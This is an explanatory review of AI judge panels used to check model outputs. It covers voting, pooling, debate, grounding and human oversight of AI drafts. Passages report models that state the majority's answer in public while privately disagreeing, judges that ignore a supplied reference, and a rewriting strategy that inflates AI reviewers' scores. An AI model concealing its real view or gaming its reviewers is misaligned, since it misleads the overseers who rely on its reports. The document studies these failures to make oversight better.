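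If a system shows users the individual verdicts, as Microsoft's Council does with two reports, a larger jury will show them more disagreement. With five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, at least one dissents on 67% of questions. The majority is right on 94% of questions, so most of these disagreements are harmless, but users may not see them that way.

Sasahara and colleagues calculate how this changes as the jury grows. They disregard lone dissenters and count a jury of $k$ judges as visibly divided if at least two judges are on each side. With $q=1-p$, this happens with probability

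$$1-q^{k-1}(kp+q)-p^{k-1}(kq+p)$$

for juries of four or more. With 20 judges who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet the jury is visibly divided on 61% of questions.

As judges join, the chance of a correct majority and the chance of a visible split both approach 100%, at rates that depend on the judges' accuracy, $p$. For a large jury, each extra judge multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by about $2\sqrt{pq}$, where $q=1-p$, and the chance of a near-unanimous vote, with no visible split, by about $p$. The two factors are equal when $p^2=4pq$, or $p=4q$, which gives an accuracy of 0.8. At 0.8 or above, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. Below 0.8, a visible split becomes more likely once the jury is large enough, starting at 32 judges for an accuracy of 0.75, 14 for 0.7 and 6 for 0.6.

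The calculation gives a builder an idea of how much disagreement to expect when nothing has gone wrong. The 0.8 threshold has little direct use for juries of three or five, and it isn't a minimum standard for judges. A divided jury can still have a correct majority, and a larger independent jury is more accurate whether its judges score above or below 0.8.

The margin of a vote also indicates how reliable the verdict is. Suppose 14 independent judges are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. A 2-to-0 vote between two such judges would be equally reliable, because only the difference between the two sides matters when judges are independent. Users are therefore right to trust a narrow result less. Sasahara and colleagues suggest showing the margin, explaining how often splits occur, and keeping a minority's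 warning visible if it concerns a serious risk. They haven't tested whether this helps users make better decisions.

Too little disagreement can also be a warning. In the team's simulations, 14 independent judges with an accuracy of 70% are visibly divided on 95% of questions, but strongly correlated judges with the same accuracy are divided on only 63%. The correlated jury's answers look more certain, but the jury is unanimously wrong about once in 66 questions, compared with once in 20 million for the independent one. A builder can compare the observed rate of splits with the rate the formula predicts. Easy questions and differences in the judges' accuracy can also reduce splits, but if a large shortfall remains after allowing for them, the judges are probably making the same mistakes.

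## Pooling objections and letting reviewers confer

A jury can vote on whether to release an output, or it can pool its objections so that the system acts on anything a single member raises. Pooling keeps objections that a vote would discard because only one reviewer made them, but it also keeps every reviewer's false alarms.

### What each rule catches

Suppose three reviewers, working independently, each catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of correct outputs. All three miss an error with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so a system that acts on any flag catches 93.6% of errors. All three pass a correct output with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the same system flags 27.1% of correct outputs. A system that acts only when at least two reviewers flag an output catches 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8% of errors and flags 2.8% of correct outputs.

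If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, acting on any flag catches 47 errors, acting only on a majority catches 32, and using one reviewer catches 30. The false-alarm rate is the same as in the previous section's example, so these rules again produce 257, 27 and 95 false alarms, respectively.

Real reviewers tend to miss the same errors, which shrinks the gain from pooling. In the table's "overlapping" columns, each reviewer catches 90% of one half of the errors and 30% of the other, which is still 60% overall. A tenth of the correct outputs also look odd, and each reviewer flags 55% of those and 5% of the rest.

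| Rule | Errors caught, independent | Errors caught, overlapping | False alarms, independent | False alarms, overlapping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One reviewer | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Any of three flags | 93.6% | 82.8% | 27.1% | 21.9% |
| At least two of three flag | 64.8% | 59.4% | 2.8% | 6.4% |

When the reviewers' catches overlap, pooling misses 17% of errors instead of 6%, and a majority vote does slightly worse than a single reviewer. The correlation between two reviewers' catches is 0.375 here, close to what Kohli measured among nine judges. If all the reviewers flagged the same outputs, both rules would give the same result as one reviewer.

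Pooling also helps when a long report contains several errors. Suppose a report has ten errors. All three reviewers find the same four, and each finds two more that the others miss, so each finds six. The pooled list contains all ten, but a majority vote on each error would keep only the four that all three found.

The objections have to be specific, though. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026), four models reviewed 200 papers that journals such as *Nature* and *Cell* had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for every paper, and another did so for only 17.5%. A system that held back a paper whenever any model recommended this would have held back all 200, though surely not all of them had serious faults. On copies with one planted flaw each, individual models caught from 17.0% to 60.5% of the flaws.

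A reviewer should therefore list faults and their locations before giving a verdict. A list can preserve a finding that the verdict doesn't reflect. Ghafouri's judges, for example, noted that a value contradicted the record but still passed the run. Asking for specific checks can also turn up more errors, as it did in Alharbi's audit.

### A hundred planted errors

Litvak's benchmark shows how much pooling can add. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each, using a list of 62 error types that ranged from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims. Some errors altered the text and others deleted something important, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. Several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and two commercial tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, reviewed the papers. A model then checked whether their comments matched the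 planted errors.

The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the weakest, Reviewer3, caught 30. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported all measures and exclusions. No system flagged either omission.

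The models' misses overlapped, although Litvak calls the models "surprisingly uncorrelated". All 11 systems in the results table missed the same seven errors out of 100. If they had missed errors independently, the expected number, found by multiplying their miss rates, would have been 0.015. Another general-purpose model would probably miss most of the seven too, and a checklist of what every paper must disclose might help more.

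Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the reruns found no additional errors. Other evidence also suggests that a rerun is a poor substitute for another reviewer. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), three gradings by the same judge all agreed on 98.1% of checks. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) estimates that 16 votes from one judge are equivalent to about two independent votes.

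Song's experiment is an exception, perhaps because the first review left so many errors for the second to find. Litvak also didn't vary the settings that control how much a model's output changes between runs. Rerunning the same model is easy to test, but using a different model is more likely to help.

These findings are consistent with the weak results for majority votes in the previous section, because Litvak counts an error as caught if any system finds it, whereas a vote needs most of them to find it. Reviewers who make many of the same mistakes but each notice a few errors the others miss will look good under the first rule and mediocre under the second.

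Security reviews of code show the same pattern. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), GPT-5.5 opened a file three times and reported nothing, though the file loaded data in a way that can let an attacker run code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably flagged this kind of fault, so pooling the two models' findings would have caught it. But all three models tested consistently missed four other classes of vulnerability, and no way of combining their reports would have caught those.

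Litvak's benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, which is its biggest gap. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Some of these probably describe real problems in the original papers, but nobody checked. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, so some of their lead may come from objecting indiscriminately. The matches between comments and errors were also only spot-checked.

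*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has evidence on false alarms from 45 scientists who rated reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers made more factually wrong points than the human reviewers, but a larger share of their points was correct, significant and well supported than of the top-rated human reviewer's points. The AI reviewers' points overlapped far more than the human reviewers' did, so adding another model gives fewer new points than adding another person.

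Pooling therefore works best as a first stage, followed by a check of each objection. Suppose the second stage confirms 90% of the real errors in the earlier example and dismisses 80% of the false alarms. That leaves 42 of the 47 errors flagged, along with 51 of the 257 false alarms. The single reviewer did worse on both counts, with 30 errors caught and 95 false alarms, but the two-stage process requires a second check of 304 outputs in every 1,000.

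### Eight models as a conference panel

At large machine-learning conferences, several reviewers assess a paper separately, the authors reply, the reviewers discuss it, and a senior reviewer called an area chair decides. Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested how well models do at each of these stages. They used up to eight models from different families, 1,404 submissions to six conferences held between 2021 and 2025, and the recorded judgments of the human reviewers.

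Individual models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But the panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would have, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. Even when pooled, the eight reviews left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

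This is much worse than the 7% that Litvak's systems missed, but the two figures measure different things. A planted error is a definite fault, while a weakness raised by a reviewer may be a matter of judgment, and reviewers often disagree. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites experiments at the NeurIPS conference which found that about half of accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. The main measure of omissions also gave the models no credit for valid concerns that only they raised. The 33–47% is therefore best read as the share of human concerns that an all-model panel would miss, rather than as an escaped-error rate.

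When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), which summarizes the study. The researchers also had nine models act as area chair. All nine contradicted the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews.

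The deciders were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the reviews. Part of that difference is expected, because the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews. Still, a builder who takes nine matching decisions as strong confirmation could be badly misled if all nine models read the same flawed reviews.

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed and discouraging conformity. None of them restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores. They conclude that AI reviews are useful for raising concerns, but that a panel of models shouldn't score papers without human involvement.

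Shared errors are also easier to exploit. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that a single strategy for rewriting papers could raise the scores that different models gave them. Human reviewers are biased too, but their biases differ enough to partly cancel out.

### When models debate

In multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues proposed in 2023, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Early results were promising, but according to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), Choi and colleagues later found no significant difference in accuracy between models that debated and models that answered independently when both groups combined their answers in the same way. Much of the apparent benefit of debate had come from the final vote.

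A fair test also has to allow for models that would have changed their answers anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested five copies of GPT-4o on questions where they disagreed. When each copy reconsidered without seeing the others' answers, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29.3% changed to another copy's answer once the copies could see each other's. Some of these switches corrected an error, some introduced one, and some replaced one wrong answer with another.

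Showing the copies each other's full reasoning made their individual answers more accurate, but the majority vote was no more accurate than when each copy reconsidered privately, and the debate used 57% more tokens. An intervention meant to keep the copies from imitating each other made them less likely to switch from right answers to wrong ones, but also less likely to switch from wrong answers to right ones.

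Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran a larger test with three small open models. Each debate was between three copies of the same model. Copies in the control group reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing any others. Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point for two of the models, and by less for the third, compared with a vote among independent copies. It also raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with the control group. In longer debates, the three copies together counted for little more than one effective vote.

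The experiment also tested whether the models reached their new answers by reasoning. After each model had read the other answers, the researchers made it answer immediately, before it could write any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the answers that changed during debate already matched the final answer at that point, compared with 22.3% in the control group. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction. A reviewer's written explanation for withdrawing an objection is therefore weak evidence that an argument persuaded it.

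The content of the messages did matter, since the other copies' reasoning influenced the models more than their bare answers did. Information about the source also mattered, and a claimed record of accuracy swayed the models more than a professional title did. Stronger models, or a jury drawn from several model families, might debate better, but the eight families in the conference study also converged.

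### When a minority can win

Discussion does sometimes overturn a wrong majority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a mathematical model of when this happens. It follows a group choosing between a right and a wrong answer, and uses three rates:

- $c$ is how often a member who disagrees with the majority publicly states the majority's answer anyway.
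- $a$ is how often a member who does so also gives that answer in private.
- $\gamma$ is the net rate at which open disagreement moves members toward the right answer.

When almost everyone starts out wrong, the share of members with the right answer is multiplied each round by

$$1-ca+(1-c)\gamma$$

The minority grows if this is above 1, which means that $c$ has to be below

$$c^*=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

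Suppose members always reconsider when everyone they can see disagrees with them, and reach the right answer 80% of the time. Then $\gamma$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If $a$ is 0.5, the threshold $c^*$ is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. The correct minority initially grows by 27% per round if members hide their disagreement 30% of the time, but shrinks by 28% per round if they hide it 80% of the time.

The researchers measured these rates in nine language models by asking each model for a public answer and, separately, for one that no other group member would see. In the main task, each member had some of the clues, and the group could find the right answer only by combining them. Discussion helped less the further a group's $c$ rose above its threshold. The models hid disagreement less often when told to answer honestly and more often when told to value cohesion.

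Honesty isn't always enough to make discussion useful. In a follow-up with four models, forcing every member to state the majority's answer almost eliminated the benefit of discussion. Forcing members to state their own answers increased the benefit only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private. Models that reason before answering voiced disagreement more often, but their private answers also moved to the majority's more readily. Switching their reasoning off made discussion more useful. This result doesn't justify switching reasoning off for the review itself, because members of these groups could exchange only a recommendation and at most one clue per message.

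The task also suggests that discussion in pre-release review is most promising when reviewers have different evidence. Reviewers with the same prompt and the same document have few clues to share. If one reviewer has the source documents and another has the test results, each may know something that settles the other's doubt.

### Independent opinions first

Reviewers should record their objections before they see anyone else's. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that four of six models tended to conform more when votes were public, so the first round should also hide any running count. The system can then merge duplicates, remove the reviewers' names and check each objection against the evidence. After that, reviewers can discuss only the points still in dispute.

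An objection should stay on the list until evidence refutes it, even if the reviewer who raised it changes their mind. For example, if one of three reviewers reports a wrong dose and then withdraws the objection after reading two favourable reviews, someone should still look up the dose. The builder should also keep the first-round verdicts, because agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of how many reviewers independently found the output sound.

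Having reviewers record their opinions before they confer preserves only the independence they already have. The eight models in the conference study made correlated errors even when they reviewed papers separately.

A builder can decide whether to add a discussion by testing reviewers on outputs with known errors. Reviewers in one group read each other's objections and revise their own, while those in a second group reconsider alone for the same number of rounds. The builder should count the errors each group catches, its false alarms and the wrong outputs that all its reviewers approve. If the first group does no better, the discussion is only making the reviewers look more certain.

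## Giving reviewers evidence to check against

Reviewers who confer can only share what they already know. If they all learned the same outdated drug dose in training, they need a source outside the jury to give them the correct one.

Model judges struggle to grade questions they can't answer themselves, so in *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested giving them correct answers written by people. With good reference answers, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4o did with model-written ones. A model-written reference can contain the same misconception that the review is meant to catch.

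### Three judges, one false claim

In *JuryProbe* (August 2026), Tianxin Zhou and Ruixi Lin measured how often judges without references accept the same false claims. The judges were three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The researchers took short factual claims from FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset, and altered a number or a name in copies of them. This produced two sets, each with 300 correct and 300 altered claims. One altered claim said that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on July 14, 2013 (it was July 12). Another gave Bill Gates's date of birth as Steve Jobs's. All three judges accepted both claims.

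The pair used two measures. The first is the phi coefficient from the section on voting, computed only on false claims, so it shows whether the judges miss the same errors. The second is false-consensus lift, which compares how often all the judges accept a false claim with how often they would if their misses were independent:

$$L=\frac{q_{\text{obs}}}{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_m}$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of false claims that judge $j$ accepts, and $q_{\text{obs}}$ is the share that all $m$ judges accept. If three judges each accept 30% of false claims and their errors are independent, all three will accept the same false claim 2.7% of the time. If all three actually accept 10.8%, the lift is $10.8/2.7 = 4$.

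| | Altered numbers | Altered names |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average correlation of missed errors | 0.402 | 0.368 |
| False claims that all three accepted | 15.9% | 3.1% |
| Expected if misses were independent | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| False-consensus lift | 3.13 | 18.13 |

(The last three rows leave out claims that GPT-4o also failed to reject, so that very obscure facts don't dominate the result. With those claims included, the lifts are 2.69 and 13.19.)

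The lift is much higher for names, but false consensus was five times as common for numbers, so a builder should also look at the rate of false consensus. In a third set, with altered attributes, the lift was 55 because all three judges accepted one false claim out of 296.

### Grounding what the jury accepts

*JuryProbe* then tests a remedy. A jury counts as high-risk if the correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5, and chance is an unlikely explanation under a significance test. The system keeps a high-risk jury's rejections but sends every claim it accepts back to the same three judges, this time with a trusted reference.

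The table gives the results for altered numbers, averaged over ten random splits of the data. For each split, the researchers assessed the jury's risk on half of the claims and tested the policies on the other half, which contained 150 correct and 150 altered claims.

| Policy | False claims accepted | Correct claims accepted | Grounded calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote, no references | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
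| Ground only when judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Ground every accepted claim | 0.0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Ground every claim | 0.0% | 100.0% | 900 |

The majority vote has a catch rate of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 42%, so it isn't much better than guessing. Escalating disagreements settles every split vote correctly, but it misses the 20.1% of false claims that all three judges accepted. Grounding the accepted claims catches those too, with only 8% more calls, but it can't recover the correct claims that the jury rejected, which here were 42% of all correct claims.

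A builder could combine the two by grounding everything except unanimous rejections. The paper doesn't test this, but its figures imply that the combination would accept no false claims and 76.2% of the correct ones, using about 633 calls.

When a jury is high-risk, the policy is exactly the same as grounding every accepted claim, so the risk measurement is only useful for deciding whether to ground claims at all. That decision matters when references are expensive, because finding a trustworthy reference accounts for nearly all of the cost, while the model calls cost about a thousandth of a cent per claim. If the system already has the source, such as a hospital letter or a set of retrieved passages, there is little reason not to show it to the judges every time.

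### Where grounding fell short

The zero in the table is a best case, because each false claim was a small edit of a true one and the reference directly contradicted it. Zhou and Lin also used 190 false and 190 correct scientific claims from the SciFact dataset, where the judges had to compare a claim with the abstract of a published paper. Without references, the jury accepted 21.1% of the false claims. Checking the accepted claims against the full abstracts cut this to 1.6%.

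The researchers then replaced the abstracts with the output of a basic keyword search, which found relevant evidence for only 30% of the false claims when it returned one sentence and 44% when it returned three. The jury still accepted only 1.6% to 2.1% of the false claims, but it accepted 30% to 33% of the correct ones, down from 59.5% without references. The judges mostly rejected claims that the retrieved sentences didn't support, whether or not the claims were true, so a builder who looked only at the false claims the jury accepted would think the search was working well.

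Checking every claim against references can also let in errors that the judges would otherwise catch. In one set, each false claim was a true statement with an impossible addition, such as events in the wrong order or a sum that didn't add up. Without references, the jury accepted 1.3% of these. With references it accepted 13.8%, because the jury was asked whether the claim was consistent with the reference, and the reference didn't mention the added part. When only the claims that had passed a first review without references were checked against them, 0.9% got through. It makes sense to keep the reference-free check for internal contradictions and require an output to pass both checks.

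The risk rating also goes out of date when the type of error changes. A jury tested on those self-contradictory claims was rated low-risk in all ten splits, so the system would have released its verdicts without grounding. When the errors changed to altered numbers, that jury accepted 42.9% of false claims. Retesting with 95 labelled false claims detected the change in all ten splits. When only a tenth of the false claims were of the new kind, the same test detected altered numbers in nine of the ten splits but altered names in only three.

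Larger judges didn't remove the problem. A jury of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemma-2-27B was high-risk in every test on the scientific claims. It accepted more of the correct claims than the small jury (73% against 59%), but it also unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false ones, compared with 10 for the small jury. All six models are old, and the claims were single sentences, so the exact rates won't carry over to a current jury reading long reports. The paper also doesn't show that a jury rated low-risk on natural errors can safely work without references.

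### Choosing what the reviewer sees

Kumar and colleagues, whose judges did far better with the source document than without it, also tested giving judges an unrelated document or adding irrelevant documents to the true source. Without a source, one judge made 12.4 false complaints per correct answer. The true source cut this to 7.5, but an unrelated document of similar length raised it to 20.9. Mixing the true source with up to ten irrelevant documents did less harm, lowering the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points.

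When the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, it still found 98% of the errors it found with the full source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms by about 14%, and the judge still found almost as many errors.

A reference answer is a poor substitute for the source when many answers would be acceptable. On news summaries, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.769 with the article and 0.618 with the article plus a good human-written summary. With the summary, the judge flagged true sentences because the human writer had left that information out. On questions with a single right answer, adding the reference answer helped. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports the same weakness of reference answers in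 short-answer grading.

A judge can also disregard the evidence it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answer with a plausible wrong one and told judges to grade by the reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading by the reference fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, mainly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5's fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. GPT-4o's behavior would be harmful if a company had changed its refund policy and the judge still graded by the old one, even though overriding a wrong science answer might seem sensible. A builder can test for this with a few invented policies that contradict common knowledge.

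### Checks that software can settle

Ordinary software can check some outputs without a judge's opinion. Suppose a brief says that revenue rose from $4.0 billion to $4.6 billion, "an increase of 13%". A judge may well accept this, since dividing the increase by the later year's revenue gives 13%. Software that correctly divides by the earlier year's revenue gets 15%. This is a deterministic check, which always gives the same verdict for the same input.

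| Output | Check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Totals, percentages, unit conversions | Recalculate from the stated figures | Whether those figures are right |
| Prices, product codes, citations | Look them up in a database | Whether the database is complete and current |
| Computer code | Run it against a test suite | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Required length, fields or format | Count or match with a program | Whether the content is any good |
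| Formal mathematical proofs | Run a proof checker, which verifies every logical step | Whether the formal statement says what the user meant |

These checks suit outputs for which someone can write an exact rule. They can't be used to judge whether a summary is fair or a warning is prominent enough. Figures in free text are harder to check, because a model usually has to extract them before software can check them, and it may extract the wrong ones. Having the drafting model supply its figures in separate fields avoids much of this problem.

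*LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) argues that a model judging code needs more than its own knowledge, which doesn't include what happens when the program runs. The review suggests adding tools that check for common mistakes without running the code and, where the requirements are precise enough, formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification.

An exact list of failures is also useful if the system will rewrite the output. Kumar and colleagues had two open models revise answers to instructions with requirements that a program could check. The first drafts met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the revised answers met only 70%. They met 87% when the models were just told to revise, and 90% when the models received the program's list of failed requirements. That judge was unusually badly informed, but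 its feedback did nearly as much damage in a later run where it saw the user's request without the requirements. A judge could easily be in the same position in a product whose rules are in a system prompt that it never receives.

### Reviewers that search and calculate

If nobody has the evidence ready, the judge can look for it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 34 judges that use tools and found that the most common tools were code execution and search. How much the tools help depends heavily on what the judge could already do without them.

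*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of long factual answers, with errors planted in one answer of each pair. The tool it tested splits an answer into separate facts and searches the web for each. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4o picked the better answer 63% of the time without the tool and 81% with it. With a longer prompt that also asked the judge to write its own answer first, the figures were 78% and 80%. The longer prompt alone therefore produced most of the improvement that the tool did, and it is easier to try first.

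Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained small model judges to write a short program, run it and use the result in their verdict. A judge received full reward only if its verdict was right and its code ran without errors. On benchmarks that focus on reasoning, these judges beat others that reasoned only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and up to 7.7% when comparing pairs. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, the training discouraged the judges from running code.

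Long research reports are harder, because the evidence for one claim may be scattered across several papers. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built a checker for them that works in five steps:

1. It reads the whole report to establish what the claim means in context.
2. It plans several searches.
3. It summarises the documents it finds.
4. It asks each document follow-up questions about details that the summary left out.
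5. It gives a verdict with reasons, or searches again if the evidence is too thin and the budget allows.

With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, the checker was right on 83.4% of claims. Four older checkers, most of which compare a claim with short search extracts, scored between 52.5% and 58.5%, and the best general research agent scored 69.1%. The older checkers often labelled a claim unsupported when their search had failed to find the evidence. The research agents instead accepted documents that were only roughly on the topic as support.

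The comparison probably makes the new checker look better than it is, because experts revised the answer key over three rounds after seeing corrections proposed by AI agents, and in two of those rounds the agent was a version of this checker. On two outside datasets, the checker agreed with the existing labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time, which is reassuring, though those claims are simpler. It costs $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduces the cost to $0.21 per claim but also lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

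### Supported by the source, or true

Most grounded review checks whether a source supports a claim, but a source can support a false claim. If a surgeon's letter gives the wrong dose, a faithful plain-language summary will repeat it, and a judge given only the letter will approve the summary. A model may also add a correct fact that isn't in the source, which is harmless in a general answer but not in a summary that is supposed to contain only what is in the letter.

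Huang and colleagues criticise the common practice of checking a report's claims only against the sources it cites. A cited paper may be outdated, disputed or chosen because it agrees with the report, and claims without a citation aren't checked. The checker in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) also searches for evidence on uncited statements, and labels each one right, wrong or unknown. The "unknown" label is valuable as long as the system doesn't treat it as approval.

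Model judges seem to be better at assessing whether sources support an answer than whether the answer is correct. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a university policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2, and GPT-5.4 saw the passages that the assistant had retrieved. GPT-5.4's average score for support from those passages was 1.667, close to the human average of 1.632. Its average for correctness was 1.442, compared with 1.240 from the human raters. Agreement about individual answers was only moderate for support (kappa = 0.40) and lower for correctness (kappa = 0.14).

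Software can close one part of the gap by checking whether a source is still in force. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with replaced internet standards, a lookup in a complete record of replacements catches every outdated citation. Four judges that received the relevant line from that record each caught 47 or 48 of 48.

Real records have gaps, so the researchers deleted half of the replacements from the record. For the 24 affected answers, it now listed the old standard as "in force", although the judges also had both standards' titles, dates and abstracts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of the 24 from the texts alone but caught only one with the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the small open model Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. In most cases the judge approved the answer without comment. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored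 nearly all of the lost catches for the first three models but only five for Gemma.

It might be safer to run the lookup in software, show the judge only the texts, and flag an answer if either the lookup or the judge finds a problem. The study didn't test this combination, but its separate results imply that it would have caught 47 of the 48 faults with either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 as the judge. When those judges saw the incomplete record, they caught 25 and 33. The combination would also raise some false alarms. From the texts alone, the two judges wrongly flagged 6 and 8 of 48 answers that cited a standard which a later one had updated but not replaced.

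## Putting people in the loop

An AI draft can mislead people even when the evidence against it is on the same screen, just as a faulty record misled the model judges.

### What reviewers catch

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. They could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four replies were faulty, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the faults. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, and one missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

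In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the four faulty replies. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty reply unedited. Since about two-thirds missed the error, roughly a quarter must have edited the reply and left the error in. A builder who counts edits as evidence of careful review would therefore overestimate how carefully reviewers check replies. The simulation was small, and because the physicians had a draft for every message, it can't show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis without one.

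Nine in ten of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and three-quarters thought they were safe to use. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* found that medical students also had trouble judging the AI's influence. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate, and both groups rated its influence higher than the other students did. Asking reviewers whether the arrangement works can't replace testing whether they catch known errors.

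*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more encouraging results. General cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of responses from the medical model AMIE, and the researchers concluded that cardiologists overseeing the model usually spotted them. But the 6.5% figure leaves out any invented details the cardiologists missed.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) avoided this problem by planting errors in a model judge's output. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the judge's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these errors remained after screening.

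The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. In the running example with 50 wrong outputs in 1,000, a reviewer with these overall rates would catch 22 errors and raise 95 false alarms. The experts had instructions to verify the scores rather than copy them. Anyone could confirm the errors from the video alone, so errors that require outside knowledge would probably be harder to catch.

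### Wrong advice compared with no advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A random half of the physicians got sound recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

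The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with some faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference across all six cases was 14 percentage points. Both groups had sound advice in three of those cases, so the difference on the other three was probably about twice as large.

The trial compares wrong advice with right advice, so some of the gap comes from the help that right advice gives. The best-known earlier experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, has the same limitation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes that experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion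 was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

Two other experiments also tested people without the AI's output. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the median reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. This shows that an AI's failure to mark a problem can also mislead people, although the test was small and contained unusually many AI errors.

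In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family physicians carry out 260 simulated consultations, some with an AI that suggested diagnoses. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Physicians who didn't see it still did so 38.8% of the time, because difficult cases misled both the physicians and the AI. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

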